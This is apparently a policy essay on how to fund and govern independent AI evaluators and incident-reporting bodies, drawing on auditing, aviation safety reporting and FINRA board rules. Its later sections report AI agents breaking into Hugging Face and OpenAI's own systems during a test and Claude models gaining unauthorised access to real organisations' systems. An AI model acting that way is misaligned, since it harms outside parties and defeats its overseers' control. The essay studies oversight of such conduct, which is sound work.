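In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to create a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

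### The fee that pays for the PCAOB

Congress reformed company audits after Enron collapsed, but companies still pay their own auditors. A 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit overseen by the SEC. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The law also limited the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

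Public companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, and the SEC approves its budget. A company that is unhappy with an inspection can't withhold the fee. But the PCAOB only checks the auditors, and each company still chooses and pays the firm that audits its own accounts.

Supervision of auditors has had mixed results. In 2023 inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The overall rate is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky audits. This is still a poor result after two decades of supervision, though without the inspections nobody would have known about the problem.

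Inspections also depend on keeping secret which audits will be reviewed. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million over misconduct that included using confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired helped it get the lists. A body that re-checks AI evaluations would need to keep its selections from its own staff until the last moment, especially from anyone applying for a job with an evaluator or a lab.

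A guaranteed fee doesn't protect a body from being abolished either. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, though the Senate dropped the plan.

### The White House Accord

The labs' latest commitment to outside audits has no equivalent of the PCAOB. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

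- Each company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord leaves open whether its measures will later become law.

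On 3 December the six companies agreed to have the internal team, the external auditor and a timetable for technical controls in place by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards for the controls they are supposed to assess. Four weeks is also a short time to find an independent firm, check it for conflicts and agree on what it may see, so a lab in a hurry will probably turn to a firm it already knows.

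The auditor's job isn't clear either. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work. The December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to an auditor "to monitor model safety". A firm could assess controls by inspecting records and procedures, but monitoring model safety requires people who can test a model. The published terms don't settle what the auditor may publish or whether a lab can replace an auditor that criticises it.

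Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it reviews, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on the auditors' work. In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

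These critics sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, which offers accredited AI assurance, and stricter entry requirements could bring such firms more work. Their complaint is still a good one, because the going price for an audit in Gujarat was well below the cost of an honest one, as you would expect if auditors were undercutting each other. But Gujarat's auditors also had qualifications and certificates. Desai's four remedies might keep out incompetent firms, but a lab could still choose the most accommodating of the competent ones.

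The signatories could fix much of this without waiting for Congress. They could pay into one fund, let an independent administrator draw up a list of qualified evaluators, and accept whichever evaluator it assigned. The administrator would also have to set the fees, because rival companies that agree on what they will pay a supplier risk breaking antitrust law.

### Where the money could come from

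Koivula and Tlaie proposed a fund of this kind in July 2025. AI companies would contribute a fixed share of their capital spending, donors could add to it, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' association, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. This would start the fund quickly but give the labs a large say in its first rules.

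Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make companies pay into a fund for evaluations. The fund's administrator would be governed separately from the body that licenses evaluators, and neither companies nor evaluators would have a say in governing the fund. Evaluators would bid for work by submitting a detailed plan. The administrator would compare prices only among bids that were good enough, so the cheapest couldn't win by skimping on the work. Part of the money would go into a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

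A pooled fund creates one powerful customer. An evaluator that annoys one lab can look for work at another, but an evaluator that annoys the fund's administrator might lose all its work. The administrator should therefore publish the reasons for each assignment and have no control over the findings.

Industry fees can also support a government evaluator. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that help fund the government's review of their medicines. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US government and vehicle makers, and keeps the committees that judge its research independent of its sponsors. Because the two funders' interests often conflict, neither can easily dictate the results, though either could still damage the institute by withdrawing its money.

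Thomas, whose plan for a self-regulator was described earlier, would fund it with a levy on companies that supply computing power. The levy would be relatively easy to collect because there are few large suppliers, they already measure what they sell, and an AI lab would find it hard to avoid paying. It only has to be a reasonable way of raising money, so it doesn't matter much that computing power is an imperfect measure of which models are dangerous. The law would need to cover labs that run their own data centres as well as those that rent, or Google, which runs its own, would pay less than a competitor that rents the same amount of computing power. It would also need to exempt customers such as weather forecasters, who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

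Philanthropy is quicker than any of these, and has supported METR so far. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small to fund a full system of assessment. An endowment would make it more dependable, because once donors have handed over the capital, they have no annual grant to withhold. Public appropriations avoid lab money, but politicians can withhold them.

| Source of money | Who can stop it | Who would pick the assessor | Main difficulty |
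|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | Any lab, once its commitment ends | The fund | Labs may leave together |
| Compulsory fee or compute levy | Congress | The fund or a supervising agency | Needs a law |
| Philanthropy | Each donor | The evaluator often picks its own projects | Too little money, and donors have their own views |
| Appropriations | Congress and the administration | The agency | Political pressure |

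### What a hundred engineers would cost

A shared body with 100 technical staff would spend $100 million a year on them if each cost $1 million, Thomas's estimate of what a good AI engineer earns. If the body repeated one evaluation in five, as in Gujarat, and each repeat cost as much as the original, it would need another $20 million. Split among six labs, the total of $120 million would be $20 million each, not counting computing power and offices.

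Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending in 2025 at between $19 billion and $100 billion each. A contribution of $20 million would be about 0.1% of the lower figure and 0.02% of the higher one. They suggest a rate of 0.05%, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. At that rate, six companies would cover the $120 million if they spent an average of $40 billion each.

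A philanthropist could provide the same income with a $3 billion endowment if the body spent 4% of it a year. Few donors could give that much, but the labs could easily afford their contributions. Cost is therefore a weak argument for letting each lab hire its own auditor.

Capital spending is a poor basis for the bill, however, because a lab that rents its computers may have little capital spending. Total spending on computing, whether owned or rented, would be fairer. But under any flat percentage, the company that spends the most also contributes the most. If one company spends $100 billion and five others spend $19 billion each, the largest provides 51% of the money.

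### How a share of the funding becomes leverage

A lab that provides half of a voluntary fund can put pressure on the body without making an explicit threat, because everyone who works there knows that the body might have to dismiss half its staff if the lab left.

The damage the lab could do by leaving depends on its share of the budget and how much notice it has to give. Suppose it provides $60 million of the body's $120 million annual budget and leaves without notice, and the body can find $20 million of new annual income for each year it spends looking. The body is short $60 million in the first year, $40 million in the second and $20 million in the third, which adds up to a full year's budget. If the lab has to keep paying for a while after it gives notice, the body can start looking before the money stops.

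| Notice the lab must give | Total shortfall if it provides $60 million a year | Total shortfall if it provides $20 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 million | $20 million |
| One year | $60 million | None |
| Two years | $20 million | None |
| Three years | None | None |

Equal contributions limit the harm any one lab can do by withdrawing its funding. A lab that contributes one-sixth of the budget can leave the evaluator short of money for a year if it leaves suddenly, but it can't do much harm if it has to give a year's notice. Smaller labs might reasonably object to paying as much as Google. Capping any one lab's share, perhaps at 25%, would be a fair compromise as long as the others could make up the difference.

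An ordinary three-year commitment gives this protection only at the beginning. In the last few months of the commitment, the lab is again deciding whether to pay for the next year, and an evaluator about to publish a harsh report will know the renewal date. A rolling commitment solves this because the lab adds another year to its promise each year, so it is always three years away from being able to stop paying.

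The body is safer still if the lab pays in advance. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. The trustees must consent before anyone can end a board member's contract. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. Prepayment secured the board's funding for several years, after which Meta could again decide whether to fund its own oversight.

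These calculations assume that one lab leaves at a time. If a stricter test annoyed all six, they might all give notice in the same month, and fundraising could not realistically replace their contributions. Only a compulsory fee protects against that, which is the strongest reason to ask Congress for one even if a voluntary fund comes first.

A lab can also keep paying but stop cooperating, so Nguyen and colleagues tie funding to access in one agreement. That agreement could also require a lab that refuses access to still pay its full contribution, and allow the fund to spend that money testing any models the lab sells to the public.

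## Ownership of an incident-reporting body

Unlike an evaluator, a body that collects incident reports learns about most mistakes only when someone who made or saw one reports it. That person may risk losing their job, and their employer may risk a lawsuit. The body therefore has to satisfy both reporters, who want secrecy, and readers, who want to know what happened.

Publishing too much can discourage reporting. Suppose one lab has 50 incidents in a year and reports 40 of them, while another has 100 and reports five. If the body publishes a count for each lab, the candid lab looks eight times as dangerous although it had half as many incidents. It will probably report fewer the next year. American aviation faced this problem in the 1970s and solved it partly by changing who owned the reports.

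### Why pilots write to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. They reported it to their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

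After the crash, accident investigators recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, set up a national system for reporting incidents, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The FAA opened one in May 1975. It promised not to discipline people who reported promptly, unless the case involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, deliberate misconduct or gross negligence.

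That promise wasn't enough. William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced the FAA's, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to take over. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for most of it, but NASA runs it and protects reporters' identities. A committee of aviation groups helped design the system and persuaded unions and their members to use it.

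The FAA and NASA reporting schemes never ran side by side, and the move to NASA changed the procedures as well as the owner, so the change of owner can't fully explain NASA's success. But the FAA had offered pilots leniency and still gave up its scheme within a year. Pilots apparently cared about who held the reports as well as what the holder promised to do with them.

### What happens to a report

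Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, both experienced aviation professionals, read each report within five working days. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. They study some reports more closely and may phone the reporter to ask why something happened.

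The analysts then delete the names of people and companies. The staff return the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name, to the reporter as proof of filing. They put the rest into a public database and destroy the original. After receiving more than 1.4 million reports, NASA said it had never revealed a reporter's identity.

There are two exceptions to this secrecy. According to Reynard, staff send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the names still attached, and tell the reporter when they do.

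Reporters get two kinds of legal protection. The first covers the report. Under a rule from 1979, the FAA can't use it, or anything learned from it, to punish anyone, apart from those two exceptions. The second covers the reporter. If the FAA hears about the same event from somebody else, it can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was accidental;
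- it didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot should have noticed it.

The second protection was broader until July 1979, when the FAA narrowed it after a dispute over whether it should exist at all. Reynard thinks that keeping the broad version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. Reynard also thinks that a system like this needs the first protection to start, but not the second. An AI version might protect an engineer who set up a test environment wrongly, but not one who deleted records to hide the mistake.

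### Two million reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and its staff had sent 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. The fixes are often modest. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative said the airport would repaint, enlarge and move the "X" on a closed piece of pavement, a change ASRS had no power to order.

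The other 277 reports may still be useful, because Reynard's staff found that a report which looked trivial alone could point to a serious problem once others like it arrived. Similarly, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until July. An outside body with reports from several labs might have seen the pattern sooner, but only if someone had thought the traffic was worth reporting.

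Voluntary reports can't show how often something goes wrong. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic kept most aircraft on the ground, so the drop doesn't show that each flight became safer. A shared AI body should use its reports to find out why things fail, not to rank labs.

Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 although reports kept rising. Staff read every report but fully processed only about 20% of them, and full processing includes a summary in the public database. The regulator can therefore limit what people learn from the reports by leaving the budget flat, without breaking any promise to reporters. The charter of an incident-reporting body should tie its funding to the number of reports it receives.

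### The NTSB: an investigator that names names

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does nearly the opposite of ASRS. It investigates after an accident, identifies the airline and the aircraft, and publishes the evidence and its finding of the probable cause. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone or change a rule. The FAA must reply to its recommendations but can reject them. American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so a company can cooperate without helping to produce conclusions that a plaintiff could use against it.

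Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, in 1975. The crash of Flight 514 shows why this was sensible. The board's members disagreed about how much to blame the air traffic controllers, who worked for the FAA. If the FAA had run the investigation, it would have been judging its own staff. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it investigated a disaster caused by a model it had approved.

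The NTSB relies on the companies it investigates. Airlines and manufacturers supply engineers who know the aircraft, but the board excludes their lawyers and insurers, and its own staff write the analysis. The same arrangement would suit AI, because few people outside a lab understand its systems.

An incident investigator that is separate from the regulator can still be subject to political interference. In 2025, President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, a member of the National Transportation Safety Board. After the *Slaughter* ruling, members of an AI investigation body would have a better chance of legal protection against such dismissals if the body couldn't also fine labs.

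### Sharing centres in cybersecurity

Companies can also warn one another. Since the late 1990s, American industries, including banking, health care and electricity, have set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), usually nonprofits that members control and pay for. A bank that spots a new kind of attack tells its centre, whose staff can remove the bank's name and alert the other members.

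The known weakness of membership-based reporting centres is that members can benefit from others' warnings without sending their own. Suppose six labs belong to a centre, and a lab that sends a warning loses 5 units in staff time and embarrassment, while each of the other five gains 2. Every warning is worth sending for the group, which gains 10 units and loses 5. If each lab sends one warning a year, each ends the year 5 units ahead. But a lab that stays silent while the others report gains 10 units and loses nothing. Each lab therefore has a reason to stay silent, and if all six do, none of them receives any warnings.

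A government-run exchange for technical data about cyberattacks shows how much sharing can depend on a few contributors. The Record reports that the exchange went from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the amount of information shared fell by 93%, which works out to a drop of about 84% per participant. The drop was mainly due to a single federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns. A centre for six labs could lose most of its value just as quickly if the lab with the best monitoring stopped reporting.

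The Associated Press dealt with free riders by requiring every member to send in its local news. An AI centre could similarly require each lab to report certain kinds of failure. This would be hard to enforce, because if a lab keeps a failure to itself, the others may have no way of finding out.

Legal risk can also keep members quiet. In *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, Health-ISAC, the health industry's centre for sharing threat information, complains that a new federal council for companies to discuss threats lacks the protection from some legal risks that an earlier council gave participants. Errol Weiss, the centre's security chief, said companies had relied on that protection to talk candidly.

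### Where AI incident reports go in late 2026

| Channel | Who runs it | Who reports | Who sees the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A nonprofit | Volunteers, mostly using news stories | Anyone |
| OECD incident monitor | An intergovernmental organisation | Nobody; it collects press articles | Anyone |
| California's law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developers, by law; the public may also report | State officials; the public gets a yearly summary from 2027 |
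| New York's and Illinois's laws | State governments | Developers of the most powerful models, by law | State officials |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Developers of the most powerful models, by law | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Frontier Model Forum | The labs | Its members, by agreement | Its members |
| Federal cybersecurity channel | The cybersecurity agency, CISA | Companies, voluntarily | CISA and partners it shares with |

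The public databases are independent of the labs, but they mostly contain what journalists have already found. The channels that receive inside information publish little of it. None of these databases or channels combines confidential reports from inside several labs with a public record of individual cases, as ASRS does for aviation.

Outside researchers also have trouble getting reports to the right place. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* points out that a flaw in one model often exists in others, yet a researcher may tell only one developer or nobody at all. The paper proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every company affected and publish it after a delay. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith. The center would suit flaws that outsiders can find, but it wouldn't reveal what happens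 inside a lab.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that cover incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California's law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and deception by a model doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to elicit deception.

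In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the break-in didn't meet the law's threshold. An aviation system that ignored near-misses would have learned nothing from the United crew who survived. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) therefore wants California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that a state report in November recommended broader incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns.

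A lower threshold would help, but unlike ASRS, which takes reports from individual pilots, these state laws rely mainly on companies, whose lawyers will check every sentence. Reynard warns that compulsory systems may collect more reports but more superficial ones. California's law protects some employees who raise concerns, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

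The EU's law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable even if nobody is hurt. The AI Office receives these reports and can also seek fines. American pilots distrusted this kind of arrangement in 1975.

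Congress hasn't passed any comparable requirement, and the federal government's channels are voluntary. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for companies that want to share information about AI security incidents. That summer, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC to spread information about security threats. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to three federal offices, including the Commerce Department's testing centre. In February 2026, a CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

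In July 2026, the White House announced a group that brings AI developers together with hospitals, banks and other essential services to deal with software weaknesses that AI systems have found (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group doesn't require labs to report misbehavior by their own agents.

### How METR came to investigate OpenAI

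There was no standing investigator for the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI chose who would investigate. It reached an agreement with METR on 29 July. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the agreement in unusual detail.

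The two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it and how they worked together. OpenAI added the last question, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded four of the first things an accident investigator would want to know: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

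METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. It could request data and interview staff, and it spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. But METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a description that both sides accepted. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report disclosed.

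The right to describe gaps seems to have been valuable. After the second visit, METR warned in its draft that its records covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked, put the figure at roughly 30%, and invited the team back to study a larger set. METR estimates that the final records covered just over 90%. OpenAI deserves credit for providing more records, since it could have published with the warning in place. The extra data also revealed behaviour that METR hadn't known about, so a two-day investigation would have misled readers even if everything it reported had been true.

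METR published its report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own account, which METR hadn't seen in advance. Wijk and colleagues admit that knowing a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders again affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to return wouldn't have had to consider whether labs would invite them back.

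A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms, not METR for accepting them. The commenter wanted labs to grant the kind of access the NTSB gets, or legislation to require it when an incident is severe enough. This seems right because, although METR learned a great deal in six days, OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation, who would conduct it and which questions were off limits.

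Publicity about the break-in also helped uncover other cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A confidential warning between the labs might have prompted the same search, but the public wouldn't have known to ask for the results.

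### Which jobs need separate owners

Enforcement should be separate from both confidential reporting and public investigation. One agency could in theory do all three jobs and keep them separate internally. But the FAA relied on this kind of separation in 1975, when it promised not to punish people who reported, and pilots didn't trust it. AI engineers would have even less reason to trust such an agency, since they would have no experience of it keeping its word.

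Reporting and investigation can share an owner if necessary. Several countries have systems based on ASRS, with different owners. An independent charity runs Britain's, while Canada's accident investigators run one themselves. Neither owner can punish a pilot. In AI, where few people are qualified for either job, the Canadian arrangement might be the practical one, as long as investigators couldn't open the confidential files. Separate owners would still be better, because an investigator's job is to name the companies involved, and a nervous engineer may not believe that investigators can't read the files.

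The labs shouldn't own the body that receives incident reports from their employees. NASA (2021) describes itself as separate from both the reporter's employer and the regulator, and an engineer at a lab may fear their employer more than the regulator. A member-owned centre is a good place for companies to exchange technical warnings, but a worker who thinks managers are ignoring a danger needs to be able to report it to a body the labs don't own.

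Removing names from reports won't protect people who report AI incidents as well as it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and perhaps six leading AI labs. If each detail in a report fits only half the labs, three details are usually enough to identify the lab, and its managers can probably guess which engineer filed the report. The body should therefore publish patterns from several reports instead of individual accounts, and wait until the details are out of date. The law should also punish retaliation against people who report.

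Another reason an incident-reporting body would need a law is that a court could order an ordinary nonprofit to hand over its files, even if it had promised to keep them confidential. Congress could bar the use of reports in penalties and lawsuits, with exceptions for crimes and serious harm, and have a nonprofit or university run the system under contract. NASA already uses a contractor for most of the processing at its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

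The main objection to giving the reporting body and the regulator separate owners is that the regulator may not learn of a danger the body has on file. If five engineers at one lab report that the lab keeps switching off the same safeguard, the body should be able to send an urgent warning to the lab and the regulator without revealing who reported the problem. Only publishing a general article about safeguards a year later would be inadequate. After a warning, the regulator could inspect the lab and gather its own evidence, which would keep the engineers' reports out of the case.

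## Writing the charter and testing it against pressure

Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because a written rule limits how the aviation regulator can use their reports. A shared AI body also needs written limits on its own conduct. Its founders have to agree on them before anyone knows which lab will fail a test or which official will object to a report. These rules form the charter, which usually consists of a founding document, by-laws and a contract with each lab.

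Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a one-page term sheet for a body with a narrow job. It would ask labs and investors who inside the organisation can stop a dangerous AI project, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. It would then publish which answers contained a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone had used or tested, or an honest statement that nobody had used or tested one. Five to seven people would run the body. No funder could provide more than 20% of its money, and it would need two years of funding before its first judgement.

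Their draft doesn't say who appoints the members or who can change the terms. It reserves a seat for someone from institutional investment but excludes anyone from a fund being judged. That seat may be hard to fill, because the biggest funds own shares in nearly every large company. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have an interest in the idea.

### Purpose, membership and exit

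A broad purpose, such as making AI safe, lets a body respond to new risks, but a later board could use it to justify almost anything. An evaluator's charter need only say that the body tests the most capable models and tells the public what they can do and how they fail. The body should leave promoting innovation to others. Nguyen and colleagues would add a duty to keep revising the methods and to say plainly that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

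A body that could stop a launch would need a much longer charter. Rosenbacke and colleagues list what the charter would have to specify, including what evidence justifies a stop, how long the stop lasts and how a lab can appeal quickly. They also propose recording the body's decisions not to act, because supervisors can fail by never using their powers.

Membership could begin with the first labs to sign, or only once a set number have signed, as with many treaties. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer waiting for a set number when the body would have powers to stop training or releases, since a rule that bound only the first lab to join would help its rivals. For testing and publishing, I would start with two or three labs, because waiting for all of them lets the last one dictate terms.

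The charter also has to deal with a lab that expects a bad report and resigns before it is published. Under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation*, a brokerage firm's resignation takes at least 30 days and normally can't take effect while the firm owes money or faces a complaint. FINRA can still bring a complaint about earlier conduct for two years after the resignation takes effect. An AI charter could delay a lab's exit until the body has published any evaluation already under way. It should also bind the lab's subsidiaries and successors, or the lab could move the work to a new company.

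### Counting votes on the board

Thomas says FINRA's board has 12 public and 10 industry governors, but FINRA's website lists 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. Thomas's figure may come from a press release earlier in 2026, in which FINRA described a 22-member board but listed 12 public seats, 10 industry seats and one for the chief executive, which add up to 23.

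Thomas's figures are still a useful example, because two is the smallest margin Thomas recommends for an AI board. If the 10 industry governors vote together and one of the 12 independents joins them, the vote is 11–11 and the motion fails. If two join them, industry wins 12–10. More generally, when independents outnumber industry by m, industry can block a motion once m/2 independents switch sides, and has a majority once more than m/2 do.

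The table below shows how much the margin matters if each independent has a 10% chance of siding with industry on a given vote.

| Independent and industry seats | Switches needed to block | Switches needed for an industry majority | Chance industry can block | Chance of an industry majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 12 and 10 | 1 | 2 | 72% | 34% |
| 13 and 10 | 2 | 2 | 38% | 38% |
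| 15 and 7 | 4 | 5 | 6% | 1% |

Adding a thirteenth independent makes it harder for industry to block a motion but slightly easier for it to win a majority, because it still needs only two independents to switch and there is one more who might. Replacing industry seats with independent ones works much better. These calculations assume that governors decide separately, but in practice they influence one another, so several switches at once are more likely than the last row suggests. Rival labs also won't always vote together, and an independent who sides with them may simply think they are right.

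A larger margin can cause deadlock in two ways. Labs that lose every vote may stop cooperating, and a voluntary body can't do much without them. And if the charter bars the board from acting unless independents lead by, say, eight, one independent's resignation could stop all business.

The margin of public over industry governors on FINRA's board has changed. An SEC (2008) notice listed 11 public governors, ten from industry and two chief executives, while the 2017 board had 13 public governors and ten from industry. FINRA's by-laws require only that public governors outnumber industry governors, and let the board set the number of public seats. Public governors now hold 11 of the 22 seats, so if the industry governors unite against them, they need the chief executive's vote to pass anything.

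Absences can also give industry a majority. FINRA's board can meet with a majority of its governors present, including at least half of the public ones, and nobody can vote by proxy. Six public and ten industry governors would therefore be a quorum, and industry could win 10–6 without a single public governor's vote. An AI charter should allow a vote only when the independent governors present outnumber the industry governors voting, with some industry governors abstaining if necessary.

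Staggered terms, in which only some seats come up each year, slow down anyone who gains control of appointments. They do little to protect a 12–10 board. If the 12 independents serve three-year terms, four of their seats come up every year, and industry needs only two for a majority. On a 15–7 board with five-year terms, three independent seats come up each year, so industry would take two years to gain the five it needs. Thomas recommends staggered terms of more than four years.

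Staggered terms also create regular chances to block replacements. If governors stay until a successor takes over, as they do at FINRA, a faction could keep a governor it likes by rejecting every successor. Letting an outside party fill the seat after a deadline is safer.

Another option is to require a separate majority in each bloc. On a 12–10 board, a motion would then need seven independents and six industry governors. The industry governors would have to persuade seven independents instead of two to pass a motion, but any five of them could block any motion. This rule is useful for charter amendments, where a deadlock leaves the existing charter in place, but it would be harmful for reports, because a deadlock would keep them secret. It would be better for the board not to vote on individual findings at all.

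### How a public seat stops being public

Counting seats doesn't reveal composition drift, because a seat keeps its label when its holder's interests change. Stoltmann and Edwards describe an example in *FINRA Governance Review*. William Heyman joined the board of FINRA's predecessor in 2003 as an industry governor. The organisation reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as a public governor in 2006, although he worked for the insurer Travelers throughout. He became FINRA's chairman in 2017, still in a public seat, while also a director of a bank that owned a brokerage firm that FINRA supervised.

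Stoltmann was president of an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers, so the association had an interest in a board more sympathetic to investors. But the report's complaint about the wording is fair. FINRA bars public governors from having a "material business relationship" with a broker but doesn't define the term. Its by-laws generally treat someone as an industry governor only if they have worked in the business within the past year.

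FINRA's current public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, along with former regulators and the top lawyer at a teachers' pension fund. People who have worked in an industry understand it, and we can't tell how they vote from their old jobs, but on a board this closely divided, one or two of them could decide the result. The chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor and a senior executive at the brokerage firm Raymond James. He has held the post since February 2025, FINRA reported after its July 2026 elections. The chair's formal powers are limited mainly to running meetings and adding items to the agenda.

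Drift could happen faster in AI. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A professor who joined the board with no ties to any lab might soon own a tiny part of Anthropic through a pension fund. That wouldn't matter much, but a large holding by the professor's university or a research contract with a lab might.

A charter can't rely on the supervisor to notice conflicts of interest. Stoltmann and Edwards cite a 2012 report in which the SEC told Congress's auditors that it had periodically checked the mix of seats on FINRA's board but hadn't examined conflicts of interest. FINRA's governors must update their classification every year and report any change immediately. However, a governor who no longer fits their classification loses the seat only if a majority of the other governors agree and if staying would break the rules on the board's composition.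 An AI charter should drop the second condition and let someone outside the board decide. It should also define a business tie in numbers, such as any income from a lab above $10,000 a year, and count the income of a governor's employer and household.

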